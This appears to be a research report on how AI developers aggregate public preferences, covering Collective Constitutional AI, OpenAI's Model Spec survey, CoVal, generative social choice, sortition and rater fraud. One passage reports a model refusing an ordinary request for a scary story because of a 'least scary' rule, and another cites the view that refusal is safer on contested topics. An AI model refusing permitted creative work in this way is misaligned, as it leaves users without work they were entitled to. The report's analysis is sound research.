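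Not every lottery over answers is proportional. Nash learning, which always gives X in the running example, follows a rule called maximal lotteries. This rule spreads probability over several answers when majority preferences form a cycle (see the survey of social choice methods by Halpern and colleagues, 2026). *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to rankings of language models and finds that it can favour models that perform very badly for some groups of users. The paper proposes a version that guards against the worst result under plausible changes in the preference data.

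### Skewed pools and careless raters

None of these methods corrects for who is in the pool. Without weights, 73% of the comparisons in the running example favour X, so the proportional rule gives Y 27% of the time instead of 41%. A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions likewise has 27% of its weight on those that prefer Y. Post-stratification would fix this, but it requires the group labels that these methods were meant to avoid. A developer still needs some demographic data to set the weights, even though the later steps can ignore it.

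Weighting is also awkward when only a few people judge each pair. With four raters per pair and 10% of raters from B, 66% of pairs would have nobody from B, and weighting cannot add their missing opinions. If the developer calculated a weighted percentage for each pair separately, average support for X would be about 66% instead of the correct 59%. Applying the weights to individual judgements in the training loss avoids this bias, but the model must learn B's views from the pairs that B's members judged.

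These methods also preserve disagreement caused by carelessness, which is a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a rater's random errors as hidden context, alongside differences in values. Suppose 10% of raters click at random between two answers and the rest choose the correct one. The correct answer gets 95% of the choices. The proportional rule then gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and a calibrated set of reward functions has 5% of its weight on functions that score the wrong answer higher. Standard training with a small β would almost never give the wrong answer.

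Screening raters for agreement, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would also remove people with unusual views. It is safer to ask each rater about several similar pairs, because someone with a minority view will tend to choose consistently, while someone who clicks at random will not. This requires a code that links each person's judgements, but no demographic information. A developer can also decide in advance which questions have correct answers and use a proportional method only for the rest.

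### Receiving an answer based on someone else's values

If the system gives X 59% of the time regardless of who is asking, its answers match the overall division of opinion, but more than half the time members of B still receive the answer they reject. Someone who asks the same question twice has a 48% chance of getting two different answers. This variety may be welcome in a poem or a film recommendation. If an employer uses the system to screen job applications, two equally good applicants could get different results because the lottery selected different values.

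In the 2025 paper on calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues describe two other ways to use a set of policies. The system can generate an answer from each policy and either show the answers side by side or combine them into one statement, or it can select the policy that best fits the user's stated preference. A range of answers suits open-ended advice, but it takes longer to read and makes a policy with a small weight as visible as one with a large weight, unless the system also shows the weights. Letting users choose gives them answers closer to their own values but requires them to disclose something about themselves. Keeping the set small limits how narrowly a system can tailor its answers, which Halpern and colleagues see as a safeguard against echo chambers. They also note that on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing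 the public's disagreement, although even an answer that seems neutral can contain a hidden bias.

A developer can also spread influence across questions instead of drawing lots on each one. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* treats choosing the preferred response to each prompt as one decision in a series, and requires each group's influence over the series to be proportional to its size. If a group that makes up 30% of the population disagreed with everyone else on ten questions, it would decide about three of them. Each question could then have one consistent answer, and the group would not lose every time, although the three questions it decided might be the ones it cared about least.

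## Writing a constitution with public input

The methods described so far train a system on raters' choices between answers. A developer can also ask people to propose rules and vote on them, then train the system on the resulting constitution. In 2023 Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans drafted the rules and how a model trained on them behaved.

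### Collecting statements

Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the company did not track. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilots without this screen often submitted nonsense. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But discussing a subject takes more interest than having heard of it, and matching on the four attributes does not correct for that difference in interest.

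Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for learning what large groups of people think. Each person votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on, but participants do not debate one another. The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, they let participants add statements only after casting 30 votes.

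Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed about three-quarters of the statements before anyone counted votes, leaving 275. The removed statements were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant, unintelligible or impossible to carry out through a constitution. Moderators rewrote statements where they could, turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI, but they cut a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because a constitution cannot give a model that ability.

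### Group-aware consensus

Polis uses each participant's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people differ most. It then groups people who are close together on the map. In this case it found two opinion groups.

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. For a statement s, this is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × … 

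with one term for each opinion group. Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Scores for the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so that the training method would work as it had before. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which was not based on a view about how much agreement a rule needs. If support is equal across groups, a statement needs about 85% in favour in each of two groups to reach the cut-off, or about 90% in each of three.

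The table applies this cut-off to the running example, treating A and B as the opinion groups. The last three statements are new.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Support in population | Group-aware consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give answer X | 80% | 10% | 59% | 0.08 | Dropped |
| Give answer Y | 20% | 90% | 41% | 0.18 | Dropped |
| Rule that A favours | 95% | 70% | 88% | 0.67 | Dropped |
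| Rule that matters mainly to B | 60% | 95% | 71% | 0.57 | Dropped |
| Rule with even support | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.77 | Kept |

Each opinion group counts equally, whatever its size, so the scores would be the same if group B were 1% of the population. Y scores higher than X although fewer people support it. The third and fifth statements have almost the same support overall, but only the one supported evenly across groups passes.

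The number of groups also affects the result. If Polis had split A into two halves with identical opinions, X would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 and Y would score 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036, so X would rank above Y. An extra group can also make it harder for any statement to reach a fixed cut-off.

### A veto without a vote of its own

With two groups, a statement fails whenever more than about 28% of either group withholds agreement, even if everyone in the other group supports it. A minority that forms an opinion group can therefore block any rule it rejects, which gives it far more protection than a reward model trained on pooled comparisons does. It could also block rules tactically by coordinating its votes.

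The same formula prevents the minority from adopting a rule that matters mainly to its own members. In the fourth row of the table, the 40% of A who do not agree might all have voted "pass" because the rule would never affect them, but those votes lower the score as much as votes against the rule would.

The final constitution fits this pattern. It includes none of the starting statements that proposed prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, rectifying historical injustices or respecting non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's own constitution had three principles about avoiding harm or offence to people with non-Western backgrounds and one about people from poorer or less industrialised countries, but the public version has no equivalent. People outside the United States, who had no vote, lost protections that the company's staff had given them.

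A rule for a minority can still pass if other people sympathise with it. Both groups supported a principle that the AI should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic's constitution had no close match for this principle. The company later used this project to add a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

A minority can also lose its veto if the clustering doesn't place it in a group of its own. Suppose a minority makes up 8% of participants and belongs to an opinion group containing half of all participants. If the whole minority rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, support is 84% in that group and 100% in the other, and the statement passes with a score of 0.84. The minority would have to be about 14% of all participants to block the statement alone.

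Huang and colleagues concluded that polarisation was low. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median was 0.25. However, a statement that 90% accept and 10% reject scores only 0.2, so the median could be low even if a small group rejected many of the rules. Breaking the votes down by demographic group could have shown whether this happened, but for privacy reasons the researchers did not do this.

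### Turning statements into principles

Constitutional AI uses principles written as instructions for choosing between answers, so the researchers rewrote the selected statements in that form. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also merged statements that expressed similar ideas, and ended with 75 principles. Sana and colleagues later used the same principles to test their panels.

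Merging duplicates affects how much each idea counts, because training draws principles at random. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that keeping duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and said it was unsure whether it had made the right choice. Merging could help minority concerns by stopping popular ideas from crowding them out, but its effect depended on how finely the researchers divided each topic. Thirteen statements about honesty and accuracy became eight principles, while three about disability became one, so the ratio between the two topics rose from about 4:1 to 8:1.

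Some of the principles that passed are very general, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable". Almost anyone can agree with these, but during training an AI model picks which answer is more acceptable, so consensus on them gives the public little influence over contested cases. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest asking for more specific rules or for judgements about particular cases.

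When both sides of a dispute are left out of the constitution, other parts of the training also end up settling it. For example, participants disagreed about whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, and the constitution includes neither rule. The system must still answer questions on the subject, so its answers depend on the remaining principles, the starting model and the human comparisons used to teach helpfulness. If those comparisons came from the raw pool in the running example, 73% of them would favour X, and the majority would win despite B's veto over the written rules.

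### How the trained model behaved

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The "Public" model used the new one and the "Standard" model used Anthropic's. The last two rows of the table below are Elo scores, which are based on how often people preferred one model to another. People made 500 comparisons for each pair of models.

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
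| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and only barely. A gap of 22 Elo points means people would prefer the Standard model about 53% of the time, so adopting the public's rules lowered performance only slightly on these measures.

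The clearest benefit was on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not give enough information to answer. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. The accessibility principle may explain the improvement for disability, but the researchers did not retrain the model without it to test this.

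A comparison with American opinion surveys was less favourable. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the Public model's were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the Standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model followed the public's principles on impartiality and so declined to answer political questions more often. Rules from a representative sample had therefore made the model's answers less representative of the population. This is not necessarily a failure, since people may want an assistant that keeps out of politics, but following the public's rules is a different aim from reproducing its opinions.

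Some answers reflected particular principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was real, while the Standard model responded that it had no view. The Public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because participants had approved a rule favouring the response that is "least scary". The participants may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction, and might have reworded the rule if they had seen examples of it in use.

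The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. Anthropic also says that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. This matters most for rules that protect small groups, since ordinary prompts seldom concern those groups. Other choices by the developers also had large effects. For example, early versions of both models apologised for harmful behaviour when a user just said "hey", until the researchers reduced the weight of the harmlessness data.

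### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked members of the public to judge examples rather than write rules. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population.

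Participants each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model then used it to rank the same answers, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

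An average agreement rate of 80% may hide a group that the document serves badly. If 90% of participants agreed with it 85% of the time and the other 10% agreed only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants to future research.

OpenAI turned the results into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. This favours common views, because a change that satisfies only a few people barely moves the average. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the system to respond to indirect signs of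 suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. A researcher is more likely to notice a minority's reasons, but OpenAI expects this method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

Company staff then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes three of the outcomes:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or demographic group.
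- It declined to allow more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting.
- It deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported, until it had developed safeguards.

OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political content is serious. Participants judged individual answers and had no reason to consider what would happen if campaigns produced millions of them. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualised or segmented campaign messages even when a person reviews them first. Still, OpenAI held the veto and rejected popular requests. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what people want but had no authority to decide.

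### Keeping and discarding criteria in CoVal

OpenAI researchers later released data from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add and rate their own.

The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. In its scoring rule, each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

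average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated at 10. This gives unusual concerns far more influence than a vote would. The rule also accounts for strength of feeling. If some people rate a criterion at 5 and the rest rate it at −10, the average turns negative once more than a third of them oppose it.

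The core version keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither criterion. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", it includes a criterion that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as morally legitimate, a view that many religious families would reject.

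In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt and checked how often each version's scores put a pair of answers in the same order as the average ranking. The full version matched 75% of the time and the core version 76%. Removing the conflicting criteria barely changed how well the scores matched the average ranking, but the test could detect little of any harm to a minority, because averaging had already hidden most of the minority's disagreement.

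Small groups were also missing from much of the data. About 17 people contributed to each prompt on average. If a group made up 2% of participants and the researchers assigned prompts at random, about 71% of prompts would have had nobody from that group.

### A slate with a statement for every large group

Generative social choice, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a slate rather than a consensus. The slate is a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion. If n people take part and the slate has k statements, each statement represents n/k people.

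Participants first describe their views in their own words. A language model then writes candidate statements and predicts how much each participant would agree with them. To choose a slate of k statements for n participants, the method looks for a statement that some group of n/k people all rate as highly as possible, adds it to the slate and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining people until the slate is full.

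The slate is meant to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. It fails if everyone in some group of n/k people rates the same missing statement at or above a certain level of agreement and rates the statement assigned to them below that level. The guarantee assumes that the language model performs both tasks perfectly, which it can only approximate. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said that a slate of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

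Suppose 1,000 people match the target population in the running example, so that 590 prefer X and 410 prefer Y. On a slate of five, each statement represents 200 people. If this were the only issue, three statements would support X and two would support Y. The rule that matters mainly to B failed under group-aware consensus, but it would get a statement here if B's members cared about it more than anything else, because its 285 supporters in B are enough even if everyone in A is indifferent.

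The protection depends on the group's size. A united group of 10% of participants is guaranteed a statement only if the slate has at least ten statements, and a group of 1% needs a slate of at least 100. Unlike group-aware consensus, which gives even a very small opinion group a veto, generative social choice gives no group one, so B could see its own statement on the slate next to another that it finds offensive.

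Statements on a slate can also contradict one another, which is acceptable in a summary of public opinion but awkward in a constitution. If training drew one of the five statements at random for each comparison, X would win 60% of the time. If the starting model gave X and Y equally often, standard training at β = 0.1 would make it give X about 98% of the time. A developer who wants to preserve the balance of the slate therefore needs one of the proportional training methods.

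### Principles drawn from reasons and values

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, which drafts a constitution from what people have already written. Half of the principles come from raters' explanations of their choices, and half come from general statements in PRISM's opening survey about how an AI should behave.

Written reasons help because one choice can fit many principles. In one example, a user wrote a nonsense sentence and a rater preferred the longer of two replies that asked for clarification. The rater had found the shorter reply dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater wanted more detail. General statements add concerns that seldom come up in ordinary conversations. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the explanations.

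A language model first breaks each person's general statement into separate principles. The method then groups similar principles using proportionally fair clustering, which aims to keep the different value groups in the data represented. This resembles the guarantee in generative social choice, but it applies only to the clusters. To choose the final principles, the method ranks clusters by how similarly their members are worded, as a rough measure of consensus. In the test, it kept only the top five. A concern that 200 people express in varied ways could therefore lose its place to one that a few people express in nearly identical sentences. Minorities that are represented in the clusters can also be left out of the final principles.

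In a survey, 51 people compared the new constitution with one that a model had inferred from raters' choices alone. Forty-one preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI used by the US population. The comparison does not isolate the value of written reasons, because only the new constitution drew on the PRISM statements, and participants often mentioned the ethical and safety principles that those statements supplied. The survey measured overall preference and did not report whether any group objected.

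The projects differ most in what a minority can block and what it can secure.

| Method | Can a minority block a rule? | Can it secure a rule that others care little about? |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware consensus | Yes, if it forms an opinion group | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | No | Only if the company's staff adopt it |
| CoVal, core version | Only if strong opposition lowers the average rating enough | Only if the average rating is among the highest |
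| Generative social choice | No | Yes, if it is large enough for the length of the slate |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | No | Only if its members' wording is similar enough |

### Approving the constitution as a whole

Bell and colleagues also asked 50 other people to rate principles from the two constitutions one at a time. These people showed no significant personal preference for either set, and they rated the principles inferred from choices alone slightly higher on fairness. People had strongly preferred the new constitution as a whole without preferring its individual principles, probably because they cared about what each list covered. The other constitution consisted almost entirely of advice on style and clarity.

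Statement-by-statement voting, as in Polis, cannot record a preference of this kind, and it also prevents groups from compromising. The rule that A favours and the rule that matters mainly to B both failed earlier on their own. If 88% of each group would accept the two rules together, the pair would score 0.77 and pass. A minority could then get a rule it needs by accepting one it mildly dislikes.

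A developer could allow for this by asking participants to choose between complete constitutions after the drafting stage. Bell and colleagues say that stakeholders should discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone uses it to train a model. OpenAI did not check its final changes with participants. Reporting participants' choices separately for each opinion group and demographic group would show whether a minority had accepted the whole document or had been outvoted. If the groups could not agree on any version, the developer could write separate constitutions for different communities, an option Anthropic raised in a December 2023 policy memo.

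## False identities and repeat participation

Quotas and post-stratification both depend on what people say about themselves. Quotas give members of under-represented groups a better chance of selection, and post-stratification gives their responses more weight. Anyone who falsely claims to belong to such a group gets the same advantage.

### What a false claim is worth

Suppose 25 members of A who prefer X tell the developer that they belong to B. The records now show 875 members of A and 125 of B, so the weights become 0.7 / 0.875 = 0.8 for A and 0.3 / 0.125 = 2.4 for B.

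| | Everyone honest | 25 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight held by the 25 | 1.9% | 6% |
| Share held by the 100 real members of B | 30% | 24% |
| Recorded support for X in B | 10% | 28% |
| Overall support for X | 59% | 64% |

The real members of B lose six points of influence. Four go to the 25 people who lied, and two go to the honest members of A, whose weights rise slightly because their group now looks smaller.

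Without weights, the lie would not change the result, because X has 73% of the raw choices either way. The more a developer corrects for under-representation, the more a false claim can affect the result. If the two groups had equal weight, the same 25 people would raise support for X from 45% to 54% and reverse the result.

Under max-min training, the effect depends on how the developer sets the reward scale. The false members make B look less opposed to X, shrinking the gap between its rewards for Y and X from 2.20 to 0.94. If each group's less-liked answer has a reward of zero, B now needs Y more often to match A's expected reward. The policy then gives X 41% of the time instead of 61%, so the lie backfires. If each group's preferred answer has a reward of zero, the lie raises X's share from 39% to 59%. This kind of lie doesn't affect methods that use no demographic labels, such as Polis's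 opinion groups.

### Payment and influence

Some people lie about who they are to earn money, and others might do so to change the result. Those who want money try to qualify for as many tasks as possible and finish them quickly. If 25 outsiders joined the pool as members of B and chose at random, B's recorded support for X would rise from 10% to 18%, and overall support would rise to 61%. Random choices pull B's recorded views towards an even split on every question, which hides the group's distinctive views.

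If the 25 outsiders had joined to promote X, overall support would reach 64%. Attention checks would probably miss them, because they would have a reason to read carefully and could answer every other question honestly.

The evidence for the payment motive comes mainly from opt-in polls, which people can sign up to take for a small reward. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an experiment in which respondents were asked whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, something almost nobody has. Among those under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of other respondents.

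Respondents who give false identities can make an opinion look more common in a group than it is. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

Why these respondents claim to be young or Hispanic is less clear. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, suggests that researchers often look for people in these groups, so claiming to belong to one brings more paid surveys. Another possible reason is that surveys often ask about Hispanic identity with a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything. The same pattern appeared in Mercer's own survey of 11,114 people, even though it had no demographic quotas and a false claim therefore brought no advantage. The survey's menu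 of birth years also began with 2006, which may have made people who picked from the top look young. Having raters choose their group from a randomly ordered list can reduce accidental false claims, but not deliberate ones.

### Three ways to screen respondents

Mercer tested three ways of removing bogus respondents. The first used trap questions, such as whether people used an invented social network called Fizzypress or had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). The second was a commercial service that checks people's answers and devices before a survey starts. The third asked for a name and address and kept only people whose details matched a national file of registered voters.

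| Screening | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of being listed first | Harris's lead over Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points | 7 points |

The middle two columns show careless answering among the people who remained. Trap questions and the commercial service reduced it, while matching to the voter file increased it. About half of the respondents refused to give their contact details. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Voter-file matching therefore discarded many honest people who valued their privacy, while some bogus respondents still supplied details that matched a real voter.

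The last column shows that removing bad data can make a result less accurate. Trump won the 2024 election by about two points, and the unscreened sample had the candidates tied. Harris's supporters were over-represented among the genuine respondents, but bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump, which hid this imbalance. In an earlier survey about the 2020 election, respondents who answered yes to nearly every question favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many of them simply name the winner. A developer should therefore recalculate the weights after screening and check the result against something known about the population.

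### When a quota attracts fraud

A British poll shows how quotas can make this worse. In 2024 the polling company YouGov ran a survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, and found that 12% of people attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The rise seemed especially strong among young people. But according to Pew Research Center, random-sample surveys show no clear evidence of a Christian resurgence.

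The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent respondents in the data. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov accepts that it had not used some of its anti-fraud measures properly. It adds that the survey was particularly vulnerable because its quotas combined age with ethnicity to represent young people from each ethnic group. Few genuine respondents were available in those categories, and fraudsters target groups they expect to bring them more surveys and rewards. YouGov estimates that the fraud changed the main result by a few points, but it cannot measure the full effect because it can't apply some of its newer checks to old data.

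These cases come from opinion polls. Raters whom AI developers recruit through similar online marketplaces have the same financial motive. It would be harder to join a small team of contractors in close contact with researchers, like the one used for InstructGPT, under several false names.

Lying about group membership to influence an AI system is a more theoretical concern. PRISM's participants had no reason to expect that describing themselves in a particular way would give them more influence, because they answered in late 2023, more than two years before Sana and colleagues weighted their feedback by demographics. PRISM's results are therefore weak evidence of how honestly people would describe themselves if a developer announced such weights in advance.

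### Claiming a scarce trait in a lottery

In a lottery with quotas, someone can get a seat by lying about which group they belong to. On the panel of 200 from the running example, LEXIMIN gives 54 seats to the 100 members of B and 146 to the 900 members of A. A member of A has a 16% chance of selection, but one who claims to belong to B has a 53% chance. If 25 members of A made this claim, real members of B would hold about 43 of the 54 seats on average. No selection method can prevent this, because the quota reserves at least 54 seats for people recorded as B.

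When quotas cover several attributes, LEXIMIN can make a liar's selection certain, as in this example adapted from one in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. A panel of 20 must be half men and half women, and half its members must have a degree. The pool contains 1 man with a degree, 250 men without one, 250 women with a degree, and 499 women without one. To meet both quotas, the panel must have equal numbers of men with a degree and women without one.

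LEXIMIN starts by raising the lowest chances of selection, which belong to the 499 women. A woman can be selected only if the man with a degree is too, so LEXIMIN always selects him. If a man without a degree falsely claims to have one, LEXIMIN always selects both him and the man with the degree, because this doubles the women's chances. The lie raises his chance of selection from about 4% to 100%.

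| Method | Each man recorded as having a degree | Each woman without a degree |
|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 0.40% |
| Goldilocks | 32% | 0.13% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 38% | 0.15% |
| Minimax | 4% | 0.02% |

Minimax, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, removes the reason to lie but leaves the 499 women with almost no chance. The Goldilocks rule, which the 2024 paper introduces, is a compromise. It chooses the lottery that minimises

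(highest probability / average probability) + γ × (average probability / lowest probability)

The first term grows when someone's chance is far above average, and the second grows when it is far below. The number γ sets their relative importance, and the table uses γ = 1. In the example, the average chance is 2%. Goldilocks gives each of the two men about 16 times the average and each of the 499 women about a sixteenth of it.

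The paper also proves that in a pool of n people, no member of a group of c liars can raise their own chance of selection by more than a constant times √c/n, so a larger pool reduces the gain. On data from real citizens' assemblies, Goldilocks usually came close to LEXIMIN's lowest probability and Minimax's highest probability at the same time.

However, the proof applies only when every combination of attributes in the pool has more members than the panel has seats. The two men in the example are far too few, and many combinations in a real rater pool would be too small as well. The PRISM pool that Sana and colleagues used had 1,394 raters for a panel of 145, so at most nine combinations could have more than 145 members. The researchers set quotas on seven attributes, which can form many more combinations than nine.

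*Maximally Random Sortition* instead makes every valid panel equally likely. The paper proves that, under similar assumptions, this gives the best possible resistance to three kinds of manipulation: raising one's own chance, lowering someone else's, and shifting seats towards a chosen group. In the example, the results are close to those of Goldilocks, although the method does not aim for any particular probability. On real assembly data, the method was less fair to individual volunteers than LEXIMIN, but fairer than the older Sortition Foundation algorithm.

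Allowing any valid panel to be drawn also makes it harder for an outsider to guess whom to bribe in advance. LEXIMIN is more predictable because it usually spreads its probability over relatively few panels, so some people are much more likely to be selected together. A variant of the any-valid-panel method keeps selection probabilities chosen by the organiser and makes everything else as random as possible. If those probabilities come from LEXIMIN, though, claiming a scarce trait still improves a person's chance of selection.

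The work on sortition consists of proofs and simulations, and the proofs assume that liars know the selection algorithm and the whole pool. A volunteer would usually have to guess which traits are scarce, but could easily guess that people without a degree seldom volunteer.

### Duplicate accounts and automated raters

Opening several accounts multiplies the benefit of a false claim. If one member of A opened five extra accounts and registered them all as B, those accounts would together hold 1.4% of the total weight, about 18 times the share of an honest member of A. Dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made does not prevent this, because the developer counts each account as a separate rater.

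AI makes it cheaper to run many accounts. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy describes a hypothetical person who runs five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 each, and earns $30,000 a month. On Pew's panel, where people cannot enrol themselves and take fewer than two surveys a month on average, a cheat could earn about $22.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate has confused three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey panel. They accept that the first two are possible but say nobody has shown the third working at scale. One author works for Prolific, which recruited PRISM's participants, and another previously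 advised the company.

The largest direct test, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than modern AI. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance.

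Prolific funded this study too and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people in a preliminary test. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an AI respondent that could pass standard checks, objected that outside researchers could not verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to the tool. The participants had high approval ratings, so the study may have missed newer accounts.

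People who use AI to write their answers are more common. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. The share suspected of using AI ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm these suspicions. They found no one using an AI agent, but such agents were not yet widely available.

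Most of these signs would be missing from preference comparisons. Xu and Malkin relied heavily on detecting copying and pasting, but a rater who chooses between two answers only has to click. The answers may also reveal little. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, a 2026 study, found that methods for spotting surveys completed entirely by agents performed close to chance. Combining four behavioural cues from all of a respondent's answers raised the probability of ranking an AI respondent as more suspicious than a human one from 61% to 75%. Prolific's tool may do better because it also checks the environment in which someone completes a survey.

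An AI system that rates answers while posing as a member of B would be especially harmful if it replaced the group's views with a stereotype. Kennedy says AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. A developer might then see unusually consistent feedback from B and treat it as a sign of quality.

### Defences and what they cost a minority

Most defences against false members also affect the group's honest members. The following figures show several of these defences applied to the 25 false members of B.

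| Situation | Weight of real members of B | Weight of false members | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24% | 6% | 64% |
| Weights capped at 2 | 21% | 5% | 66% |
| Pool ten times larger, still 25 false members | 29% | 1% | 60% |
| Pool ten times larger, 250 false members | 24% | 6% | 64% |
| Identity check that half of B refuses and the 25 fail | 30% | 0% | 59% |
| Identity check that half of B refuses and the 25 pass | 20% | 10% | 68% |

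**Capped weights** reduce the reward for lying, but they apply to real and false members alike. Real members outnumber false ones by four to one here, so four-fifths of the lost weight comes from real members. The cap moves support for X further from the correct figure of 59%. A cap is more useful against a few accounts with extreme weights, such as those with a rare combination of attributes, than against false claims across a whole group.

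**A larger pool** works well against a fixed number of liars, such as those in a small campaign. It doesn't help if the number of liars grows with the pool, which is likely when people lie to get paid. Expanding quickly by adding cheaper platforms could increase the proportion of liars. Recruiting more genuine members of B is the only measure here that also makes the estimate of B's views more precise, but it can be expensive if the group is small.

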